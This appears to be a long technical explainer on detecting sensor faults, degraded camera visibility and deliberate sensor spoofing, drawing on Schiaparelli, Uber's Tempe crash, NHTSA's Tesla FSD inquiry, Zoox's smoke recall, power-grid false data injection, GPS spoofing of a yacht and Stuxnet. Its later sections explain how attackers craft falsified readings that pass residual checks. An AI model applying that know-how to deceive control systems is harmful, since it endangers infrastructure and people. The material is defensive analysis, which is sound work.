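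ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the lander's thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30, and that it switched on its ground systems as if it had landed. It was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit Mars at roughly 150 m/s.

The consistency check had detected a real problem, but the designers had considered only radar faults as a possible cause, and the radar was working. The inquiry board recommended simple checks that need no elaborate model. For instance, altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The radar echoes should also have ruled out the estimated tilt, because a radar pointing at the sky receives no echo from the ground.

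Simulation errors had hidden the danger. The parachute model left out changes in the canopy's area as it opened, which the board thought could alone explain the fast rotation. When NASA engineers simulated the same deployment with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the sensor's range. Running the original simulation more times would have repeated the omission. The board also believed that a 15-millisecond flag would probably have allowed a successful landing, and that the other weaknesses might then never have been found.

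### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its model predicted her path incorrectly.

The software put each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally continue along it. When the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

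| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
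| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two positions are enough to estimate a walking speed. For example, someone who moves 1.4 m towards the car's lane in one second and has 5.6 m left will, at that speed, enter it four seconds later. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it had only her latest position and could not calculate a speed, so it treated her as a new, stationary object.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even the correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross.

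The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so even without the delay it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Braking at once within these limits would have taken only about 8 mph off the car's speed of 43 mph by the time of impact, so the delay mattered less than the four seconds lost before the software detected the emergency.

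Volvo built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module could not prioritize one braking command over another.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, among other factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the software was one of several safeguards that failed.

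After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result doesn't show how the software would handle another unexpected road user.

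### Finding out which part is wrong

Fault detection establishes that something is wrong, and fault isolation identifies the faulty part. A single large residual is enough only for detection. To isolate a fault, engineers predict the pattern of residuals that each possible cause would produce and look for the one that best matches the observed pattern.

For example, a lander might carry a rangefinder, an inertial unit and a Doppler radar that measures vertical speed directly. The inertial unit alone supplies the predicted height and the inertial speed.

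| Cause | Range against predicted height | Change in range against radar speed | Inertial speed against radar speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rangefinder | Gap grows steadily | Disagree | Agree |
| Drifting inertial unit | Gap grows slowly | Agree | Disagree |
| Faulty Doppler radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Sudden bias in the rangefinder | Gap jumps, then stays constant | Disagree once, then agree | Agree |
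| Crater edge below the lander | Gap jumps, then stays constant | Disagree once, then agree | Agree |

The last two patterns are identical, so these sensors could not have distinguished a crater rim from a biased rangefinder, however carefully engineers set the gate. Telling them apart takes more information, such as a terrain map or a second rangefinder. The table also has to include the true cause. Schiaparelli's designers had considered only radar faults, so a wrong tilt was not among the possible explanations.

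Faults in camera-based systems are harder to separate because a blank image may come from a broken camera or a featureless view. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, study this problem at the California Institute of Technology. Their method reduces the images to a few test scores, such as the number of recognisable points and the sharpness. It predicts the range of scores that each fault would produce in the robot's current position, then compares these predictions with the actual scores. After each result it updates the weight of every possible fault:

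new weight of a fault = old weight × probability of the result under that fault / total for all faults

Suppose a broken lens and bad lighting start with equal weights of 0.5, and a result has a probability of 0.6 if the lens is broken and 0.1 if the lighting is bad. Observing that result raises the weight of the broken lens to 0.86. A second result with the same probabilities raises it to 0.97.

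The researchers also developed an active version of the method, in which the robot moves to learn more. The software searches for a movement that would make the predicted scores differ as much as possible between faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. Similarly, a person who sees a spot in a photograph might turn the camera to find out whether the spot moves with it.

Han and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation of a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid modelled on Apophis. They used six test scores and generated 30 scenarios for each fault to estimate its range of scores. There were three faults, each in a severe and a mild form:

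- The spacecraft rotated around the camera's axis, which disturbed the image.
- The lens broke and produced random pixels in part of the image.
- Extreme lighting hid much of the surface.

All methods, including a baseline with fixed thresholds, identified the severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the active version correctly diagnosed the mild faults. The passive version missed the mild rotation, and the baseline's results varied with the scene. Random movements did worse than chosen ones, so the benefit did not come from movement alone.

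These results suggest that a robot can learn more about a subtle fault by moving deliberately, but the test covered only three faults in simulation. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time. It also uses the robot's state estimate to predict the test scores, so a large error in that estimate, like the one in Schiaparelli's estimate of its tilt, could distort every prediction. Moving to gather information also takes time, and a car in the Tempe situation would have had little.

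### False rejections and missed faults

Raising the gate's limit reduces false rejections but lets larger faults through. The figures below apply to the original lander example, without the terrain term, and assume ten readings a second with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Limit on the score | Sudden sensor error that the gate catches half the time | Average time between false rejections |
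|---|---|---|
| 4 | 204 m | 2 seconds |
| 9 | 306 m | 37 seconds |
| 16 | 408 m | 26 minutes |
| 25 | 510 m | 2 days |

Random false rejections like these do little harm, because the next reading will probably pass. But Hakuto-R's altitude estimate was itself wrong, so later correct readings would also have disagreed with it. Finely adjusting the limit would not help in such a case. In the illustrative lander, a score of 865 fails every limit in the table.

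A gate can also miss a fault that grows slowly. If a sensor drifts by a metre per reading, each residual may be small enough to pass, and the estimate drifts with the sensor. An attacker can exploit this by keeping the residuals small.

The right balance depends on the consequences of each error. Uber's one-second delay avoided unnecessary hard braking but also delayed the response in a real emergency. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. ispace also had good reason to guard against sensor failure. Its second lander hit the Moon hard in June 2025 after its laser rangefinder failed to give correct altitudes over the last few kilometres (Han et al.).

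### Recovering from a wrong rejection

Because a gate can wrongly reject good readings, a filter needs a way to start using a rejected sensor again. The simplest is a time limit. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that if satellite positions keep failing the gate, usually for about seven seconds, the drone's filter resets its position and velocity to the satellite values. Operators can allow a larger disagreement before the reset, which makes the filter less sensitive to satellite faults. But an error in the drone's compass or inertial unit can then make the estimate less accurate before the satellite data correct it.

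Another option is to widen the gate after each rejection. In *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a forum discussion about drone software, a participant explains that repeated rejections cause the filter to increase its uncertainty until valid satellite data can pass again. In the lander example, a residual of 3,000 m passes once S reaches 1,000,000. At ten readings a second, that takes over 16 minutes if P grows by 100 per reading, but only seven readings, or less than a second, if the filter doubles P after every rejection. A broken sensor that keeps giving the same wrong value would be accepted again just as quickly, so a fast recovery should also require other evidence that the sensor is working.

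ArduPilot can also clip a large residual to the edge of the gate instead of rejecting the reading. In the lander example, the first clipped reading would move the estimate by about 294 m, compared with about 2,885 m for the full residual. Clipping would therefore limit the error from a single false spike and still let a series of true readings correct the estimate.

A system can still fail after it accepts a sensor it had rejected. Schiaparelli's software limited how long it could reject the radar, and after five seconds it correctly started using the radar's readings. But it combined the radar's distance with its wrong estimate of the lander's tilt instead of correcting that estimate. The inquiry board thought that the radar could have supplied a new tilt estimate, and that a safe landing might still have been possible.

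A system can also check whether the events its estimate predicts actually happen. Hakuto-R was still descending when its estimated altitude was zero, so if the estimate had been correct, it would have touched the ground almost immediately. When it did not, the software could have treated the estimate as doubtful and checked the rangefinder again.

For spacecraft in general, NASA (2020) recommends one command that lets controllers override the gate and another that resets the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. It also recommends keeping a backup orbit prediction that no measurement has altered since the filter started, so that controllers can restart the filter without sending a new state. These commands are of little use during a landing on Mars, where radio signals take minutes to arrive. Signals reach the Moon in about 1.3 seconds, and Hakuto-R remained in contact until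 it crashed. An override could have reached it, but controllers would have had to recognise the error while the lander still had enough fuel to descend another 5 km.

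## Detecting that a camera can no longer see

Hakuto-R's software could compare its rangefinder's reading with a prediction, but a camera in fog gives software much less to check. A simple check can catch a broken camera because it usually sends no image or an obviously corrupt one. When fog, dust or low sun hides part of the road, however, the camera still works normally and keeps delivering images. A neural network that finds no cars or pedestrians in those images can produce the same output as it would for an empty road.

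Some illustrative numbers show how misleading that output can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a car in the lane ahead. The network never reports a car that isn't there, and it finds a real one with probability d. If it reports nothing, the remaining chance of a car is:

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

In clear air, with d = 0.99, the chance falls to about 0.1%. In fog, with d = 0.2, it falls only to about 8%, so the empty-looking image is hardly evidence. A vehicle therefore needs degradation detection, a function that in effect estimates d to recognise when a sensor can no longer see or measure well enough to be used.

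### Signs of a degraded view

The simplest method is to measure the image itself, for example its sharpness, its contrast or the share of pixels at maximum brightness. Fog reduces contrast with distance x roughly as follows:

remaining contrast = original contrast × e^(−3x/V)

Visibility here means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 m, a car 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 60 m away keeps 17%. The nearby road stays fairly clear while the distant car fades, so the average contrast over the whole image can look acceptable. Glare causes a similar problem. In an illustrative camera 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high, with a 50° field of view, a car 100 m away is about 25 pixels across. A dazzled patch of 100 × 100 pixels covers less than 1% of the image but can hide that car completely. It helps to measure contrast only where the road should be, but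 a snowfield or an unlit road has little contrast even when the air is clear.

Dirt on the lens is easier to recognise than fog because it stays on the same pixels while the scene moves. Tesla updated its detection of blocked cameras for Summon, a feature that lets users move a car short distances from a phone. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that the updated software missed fewer blocked cameras in wet and snowy conditions. The US regulator closed its investigation of Summon because incidents were few and minor, so the closure doesn't show how well the new detection works.

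A second method uses the network's own uncertainty. A calibrated network is right in, for example, 99% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence. But calibration is an average, so it can hide poor accuracy in fog. Suppose a calibrated network marks 1,000 patches of road as clear with 99% confidence and is wrong about 10 of them. If 900 patches come from clear weather and contain one error, the 100 foggy patches contain the other nine, and the network is only 91% accurate in fog. Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty, but networks that learned from the same images can still make the same mistake.

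Software can also test whether an image resembles the training data, usually by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of the training images. This can reveal conditions the designers never considered. But an unfamiliar image, such as one of a lorry with a strange paint scheme, may be clear. The test can also miss fog if the training set contains enough foggy images, even though the car ahead is still hard to see.

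Finally, the software can compare the camera's image with another sensor's data or with the camera's own earlier images. If radar detects an object 60 m ahead and the camera shows nothing, one of them is probably wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Even without a second sensor, if a car the software was tracking suddenly vanishes from the image, that suggests a fault. Comparing with earlier images works only if the software detected the car and kept its previous positions, which Uber's software in Tempe did not always do.

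Each of these methods produces a score, and designers have to choose the score at which the system reacts. Suppose a car drives into dust at 30 m/s and its degradation score rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over six seconds. A threshold of 0.5 triggers a warning after 3 seconds, and a threshold of 0.8 after 5.25 seconds. The higher threshold prevents some false alarms, but the car travels another 68 m before the warning sounds.

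### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. It relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began moving away from using both cameras and radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system, which it sent to existing and new cars as a software update.

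NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after manufacturers' crash reports revealed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The comparison below comes from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) and the document of the same title that opened the engineering analysis (2026).

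| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| Estimated number of vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Other reported injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Problem under investigation | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle figures count cars equipped with FSD, not cars that have shown the problem. The change of focus in the last row matters more for the engineering question. NHTSA first asked whether the car reacted properly to poor visibility, and now concentrates on whether the car detected that its cameras were impaired and warned the driver in time.

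In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD missed the degradation or warned the driver too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check for vanishing objects could catch the loss of a tracked vehicle, but not the failure to detect one in the first place.

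Tesla started to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and it presumably would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

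The true number of crashes could be higher than nine. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far the fleet's millions of cars drove with FSD on, and how much of that driving was in fog or glare.

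NHTSA has raised concerns but has not found a defect. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the American site Electrek. Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis after a separate Tesla crash on 13 October 2026. The latest account, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), dated 5 December, also treats the investigation as open, but it is weaker evidence because the article is AI-generated.

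### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may therefore not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them, but fog and airborne dust do. The agency says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

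The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had supplied in response to an earlier request. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do, so it wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links the request directly to the decision to remove radar. The document's title sounds like an argument for keeping radar, but the title alone isn't enough to tell what Tesla tested, in which conditions, or whether the result applied to the cars that crashed.

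NHTSA also wants evidence for a claim Tesla made on an April 2025 earnings call. As NHTSA summarises it, Tesla said that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The phrase probably means that the network receives values close to the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a picture processed for human viewing. Such processing can discard differences between very bright areas, so the raw values could reveal a car that the processed picture hides.

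This has a physical limit. A pixel that can record at most 10,000 units of light will output 10,000 whether it receives 12,000 or a million, and no software can recover the difference from that exposure. A shorter exposure can help with glare, but neither method does much for thick fog or dust, where too little light from the car ahead reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the new capability and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

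The agency's questions also suggest how Tesla detects degradation. NHTSA asks about two functions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the cutoff at which they trigger. Both are probably trained classifiers that turn an image into a score. NHTSA also asks how often each one was right, missed a degraded view or raised a false alarm, and whether Tesla moved the cutoffs when it introduced photon-counting. A higher cutoff could be reasonable if the cameras now see better in glare, but otherwise it would only delay the warnings.

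NHTSA wants separate figures for how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it appears, to decide whether to stay engaged, to alert the driver and, after the alert, to disengage. Detecting the problem is of little use if the alert comes late or the driver overlooks it. In 2024 an update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how this affected drivers. Drivers might be less likely to ignore alerts if fewer were intrusive, but a silent yellow message is also easier to miss.

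Drivers may expect few problems. NHTSA asked Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, chief executive Elon Musk said that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said FSD can drive in whiteout conditions.

Glare from low sun could impair the outward-facing cameras' view of the road and also lead to the loss of a check on the driver's attention. Drivers often put on sunglasses in low sun, and Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. None of the documents on the nine crashes reports this combination, but it would be worth testing.

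### Whether radar would help

Musk's main argument against radar was that Tesla's cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. SNR, or signal-to-noise ratio, is the amount of useful information compared with random error. He has also argued that conflicting sensors confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor, according to 试驾备忘录. A third argument is that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

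The first argument can be correct for a particular design. Suppose a camera's distance estimate has an error variance of 4 and a radar's has 16, with independent errors. Averaging the two equally gives a variance of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 5, worse than the camera alone. Weighting the radar by the Kalman filter's gain, 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, lowers the variance to 3.2, so here the radar makes the estimate worse only if the system gives it too much weight.

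If fog raises the camera's variance to 400 and the gain stays at 0.2, the combined variance is about 257, a typical error of 16 m. With the right gain for fog, 0.96, the combined variance is about 15, a typical error of 4 m. These numbers are illustrative, and missing a car altogether is a worse problem than measuring its distance imprecisely. But the example shows that a system with radar still needs to detect when its camera is impaired, because otherwise it will give the radar too little weight.

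Conflicts between the camera and radar are also a problem. Radar can return a strong echo from a bridge or an overhead sign, and a car that relies on the echo may brake unnecessarily. But in fog, the same kind of disagreement may be the only sign that the camera has missed a stopped car, so removing the radar eliminates that warning along with the false alarms.

Jalopnik replied to Musk that a car should use technology that perceives more than people can, and that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. This is broadly true of radar. Automotive radar commonly uses waves about 4 mm long, far larger than a fog droplet, so most of the signal passes through. It is less true of lidar, because fog and smoke scatter its light much as they scatter visible light. Nearly all other developers of self-driving cars add both sensors to their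 cameras (Fortune, 2024), which is a reason to take the objection seriously but doesn't show how much safer the extra sensors make a car. The comparison with human eyes also leaves out that people slow down when they notice they cannot see, and a car can do this only if it detects the problem.

Tesla may have had doubts about relying on cameras alone. 快科技 repeats earlier reports that engineers warned Musk about rain and sunlight blinding the cameras, and that he overruled them. He later reportedly admitted in private messages that cameras would work better with high-resolution radar, but said no suitable radar existed. Tesla later developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then abandoned it, according to 试驾备忘录. Both accounts are second-hand, so the records NHTSA has requested should be more informative.

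Tesla's published crash figures do not settle the dispute either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions for cars using FSD, against a US average of about 699,000 miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features on go about 2.1 million miles. Measured against that baseline, FSD's advantage falls from roughly sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. The figures also leave out crashes that a supervising driver prevented by taking over, which makes FSD look safer than it would be on its own.

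These figures compare FSD with human driving, not cameras with a combination of sensors, and they average over all weather. If 1% of driving is in poor visibility and the crash rate there is ten times as high, the overall rate rises by only 9%. A serious weakness in fog could therefore barely affect a fleet-wide average. A fair test would drive the same car on the same roads with and without radar, and report results separately for fog, dust, smoke and glare.

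NHTSA has asked for similar data. It wants Tesla's validation results for reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and any comparisons between configurations. It also wants the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects with each type of sensor in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

### Smoke in Las Vegas

A recall by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, shows that vehicles with several types of sensor still need to recognise poor visibility. Zoox's robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar. On 20 June 2026, one of them, with nobody on board, encountered thick smoke in Las Vegas that hid an active fire scene. No traffic cones closed off the area. The vehicle tried to get clear, braked sharply and stopped, according to Quartz (2026). A Zoox employee then remotely guided it backwards, and emergency workers placed cones across two of the three through-lanes.

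Nobody was hurt, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) calls the event the only one of its kind the company has had. Zoox still recalled all 105 of its vehicles. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the vehicles might fail to detect heavy smoke and could get in the way of emergency workers. A week earlier, the top US vehicle safety official had told the industry to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference.

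The remedy was a software update that improves the vehicles' existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox evidently judged that its sensors already supplied enough information but that the software wasn't interpreting it well enough. For example, radar passes through smoke and could correctly detect no large object in the lane, so the software might treat the lane as usable even though the smoke itself is a reason to stay out. With lidar, the software could make the opposite error and mistake dense smoke for a solid obstacle. Zoox's account doesn't establish whether either error happened in Las Vegas.

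We also can't tell from one harmless stop whether Zoox's vehicles handle poor visibility better or worse than Tesla's. The two fleets differ enormously in size, and a Zoox robotaxi has no driver to warn. But both companies' software has to recognise that there is fog, dust or smoke, as well as look for objects in it.

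## Sensor data falsified by an attacker

An attacker can study the software that detects objects and choose false readings that pass its checks. Fog can also hide a car, but it does so by accident and doesn't adapt when engineers improve the software. Most of the software's checks look for readings that don't fit a model or another sensor. They catch many faults because a broken sensor seldom produces a false value that fits both, but an attacker can deliberately choose one that does.

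An attack also undermines redundancy calculations, which assume that sensors fail independently. An attacker who can falsify one sensor's readings can often falsify a second sensor's in the same way. This resembles a common-cause failure, except that the attacker can also choose the false value that both sensors report.

### False readings that leave no residual

The control centre of an electricity grid estimates the state of the network from meters spread across it. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can shift this estimate by any chosen amount without triggering the usual check for bad readings. They describe the meters with a linear model:

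z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, e is the list of measurement errors, and x is the list of state variables, such as the voltage angle at each point of the grid. H is a table of constants that gives the readings each state should produce. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine these constants.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂. If their combined size exceeds a threshold, it assumes that some readings are bad.

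Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, which is the change that a real shift of c in the grid's state would have caused. The best fit is now x̂ + c, and the residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These residuals are the same as before the attack, so a stricter threshold or a narrower gate would catch the false readings only if it also rejected the true ones.

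In the simplest case, two sensors measure the same quantity. In this example, the true value is 100 and the software averages the two readings.

| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 |
| One sensor shifted by 20 | 120 and 100 | 110 | 10 and −10 |
| Both sensors shifted by 20 | 120 and 120 | 120 | 0 and 0 |

In a larger system, the attacker needs to change only some of the meters. Suppose one meter measures x₁, another measures x₂ and a third measures the difference x₁ − x₂. To raise the estimate of x₁ by 5 undetected, the attacker has to raise the first and third readings by 5 and leave the second unchanged. In general, the attacker must change every meter that depends on the target variable, each by the right amount. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that this usually takes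 a lot of coordination, but that the structure of H sometimes lets an attacker succeed with only a few meters. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases change one chosen variable by altering only 10 meters.

The attacker needs to know H, which is generally hard to obtain, and must be able to alter the right readings before the control centre uses them. But the attacker doesn't need to know the grid's current state, because Hc doesn't depend on the other readings. This holds for the linear model, which grid engineers use as an approximation. In the more accurate nonlinear model, the required change depends on the current state, so the attacker would have to know that too.

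The same mathematics can be used to find a defence. If the operator in the three-meter example can protect any two of the meters, no hidden attack is possible, because those two readings determine both variables. Protecting only one is not enough. For example, if only the third meter is safe, the attacker can raise the other two by the same amount and leave their difference unchanged.

### The yacht experiment

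An attacker on a power grid has to gain access to several meters, but a satellite navigation receiver gets all its signals through one antenna. Civil GPS signals have no encryption or authentication, and their format is public, so one transmitter can imitate several satellites at once.

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas tested GPS spoofing on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65 m yacht, with its captain's cooperation. UT News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* describes how their false signals gradually overpowered the real ones without setting off an alarm. The researchers then made the displayed position drift sideways. The crew steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off course in the opposite direction. People on board could feel the yacht turn, but the chart still showed a straight line.

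Bhatti and Humphreys, who ran the experiment, explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* why the yacht's other instruments could not settle the matter. A crew can check GPS by dead reckoning, which means calculating the position from the compass, the speed through the water and the time since the last known position. But an ocean current also moves the ship, and these instruments don't measure it. The gap between the two positions is roughly:

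gap = (current + false drift) × time

The comparison reveals only the sum of the current and the false drift. In the first stage of the experiment the false drift was 0.5 m/s, which a current could explain. At that speed the yacht drifts 200 m off course in about seven minutes.

The researchers also designed a detector that compares GPS with dead reckoning and ran it on the recorded data after the voyage. The yacht's speed sensor was not working, so they used an assumed constant speed. The detector missed the slow drift. When the researchers increased the drift to 2 m/s, it raised the alarm before the yacht was 700 m off course for four of the five test schedules. Their calculations suggest that such a detector works well only if a ship has plenty of room. With a safe corridor extending 200 m to each side, the worst-case attack would have about a 90% chance of pushing the ship out before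 the alarm. The risk is close to zero once the ship can safely be 7 km off course.

The paper sums up the problem as "fraud is different from faults", and a 1995 accident illustrates the difference. A cable came off the GPS antenna of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's navigation unit switched to dead reckoning, nobody noticed, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket after drifting 31 km off its track. Afterwards, manufacturers made signal loss more obvious, and a second receiver became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the signal never disappears and both receivers accept the same false one. Comparing the radar image with the coastline can help near land, but many crews don't try it because the two often match poorly even when nothing is wrong.

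### Stuxnet's replay of normal readings

An attacker can also make false readings plausible by replaying real ones. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted the industrial controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) distinguishes two versions that tried to damage the plant's centrifuges in different ways.

The earlier version was designed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It sat between the sensors and the controller's normal program. Before interfering with the process, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop. The normal program kept running on these old values, which also went to the operators' screens and alarm software. Langner also thinks, though he is not certain, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that separate pressure controllers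 would treat any pressure as normal. This would have falsified the measurement model but not the sensors' raw signals.

An attacker who replays recorded readings doesn't need equations like those for the power grid, because readings recorded from the plant are already consistent with one another. The attack's weakness is that old readings don't respond to new events. Real readings also contain random noise that never repeats exactly, so software outside the controller could have checked for a pattern that repeated every 21 seconds. An attacker who expected this check could add new noise each time the recording repeated.

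Langner found that the later version of Stuxnet did not replay readings while it changed the centrifuges' speed, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the normal program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen value looked right. Staff could still have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

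How much damage Stuxnet did is unclear. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. His analysis is much better evidence of what the code was built to do than of what it achieved.

### Interference with aircraft and ships

Satellite navigation interference has become routine in some regions. Jamming drowns out the real signals, and crews usually notice it quickly because the receiver stops working. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps giving a position.

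*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, gives 39.9 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures come from aircraft data and don't count spoofing separately. IATA's incident reports do count it separately, and they show a 67% rise in jamming and a 193% rise in spoofing between 2023 and 2025, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Incident reports are a less reliable measure of trends because they also depend on how often crews report. A presentation by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), puts the pilot reporting ratio at 2.6% to 8.1%.

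EASA monitors interference using the positions that aircraft broadcast. It looks for possible jamming by counting aircraft that report poor position accuracy, and for possible spoofing by finding successive positions that imply an impossible speed. The speed test would miss a slow drift like the one on the yacht. In the week to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 affected flight information regions, the blocks of airspace that air traffic services manage, and marked spoofing in six of them. Over 30 days, it listed 49 and marked spoofing in ten. Many of the affected aircraft are probably not the intended targets, since IATA considers military forces the main source of deliberate interference. This may be why false positions often jump conspicuously.

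GPS interference is not increasing everywhere. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier but still far more than before the war in Ukraine, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026).

The effects can continue after an aircraft leaves the area. ICAO's presentation includes an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% reported good position accuracy again after leaving the affected area. When they reached oceanic airspace, about 10% were still broadcasting the lowest accuracy rating, which means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. False positions can also trigger false terrain warnings, and EASA wants airlines to report cases where crews respond by climbing rapidly without coordinating with controllers.

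Ships rely on the same civil signals. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that a ship with a false position can also endanger others, because it broadcasts that position to nearby vessels to help them avoid collisions.

### Misleading signs in a camera's view

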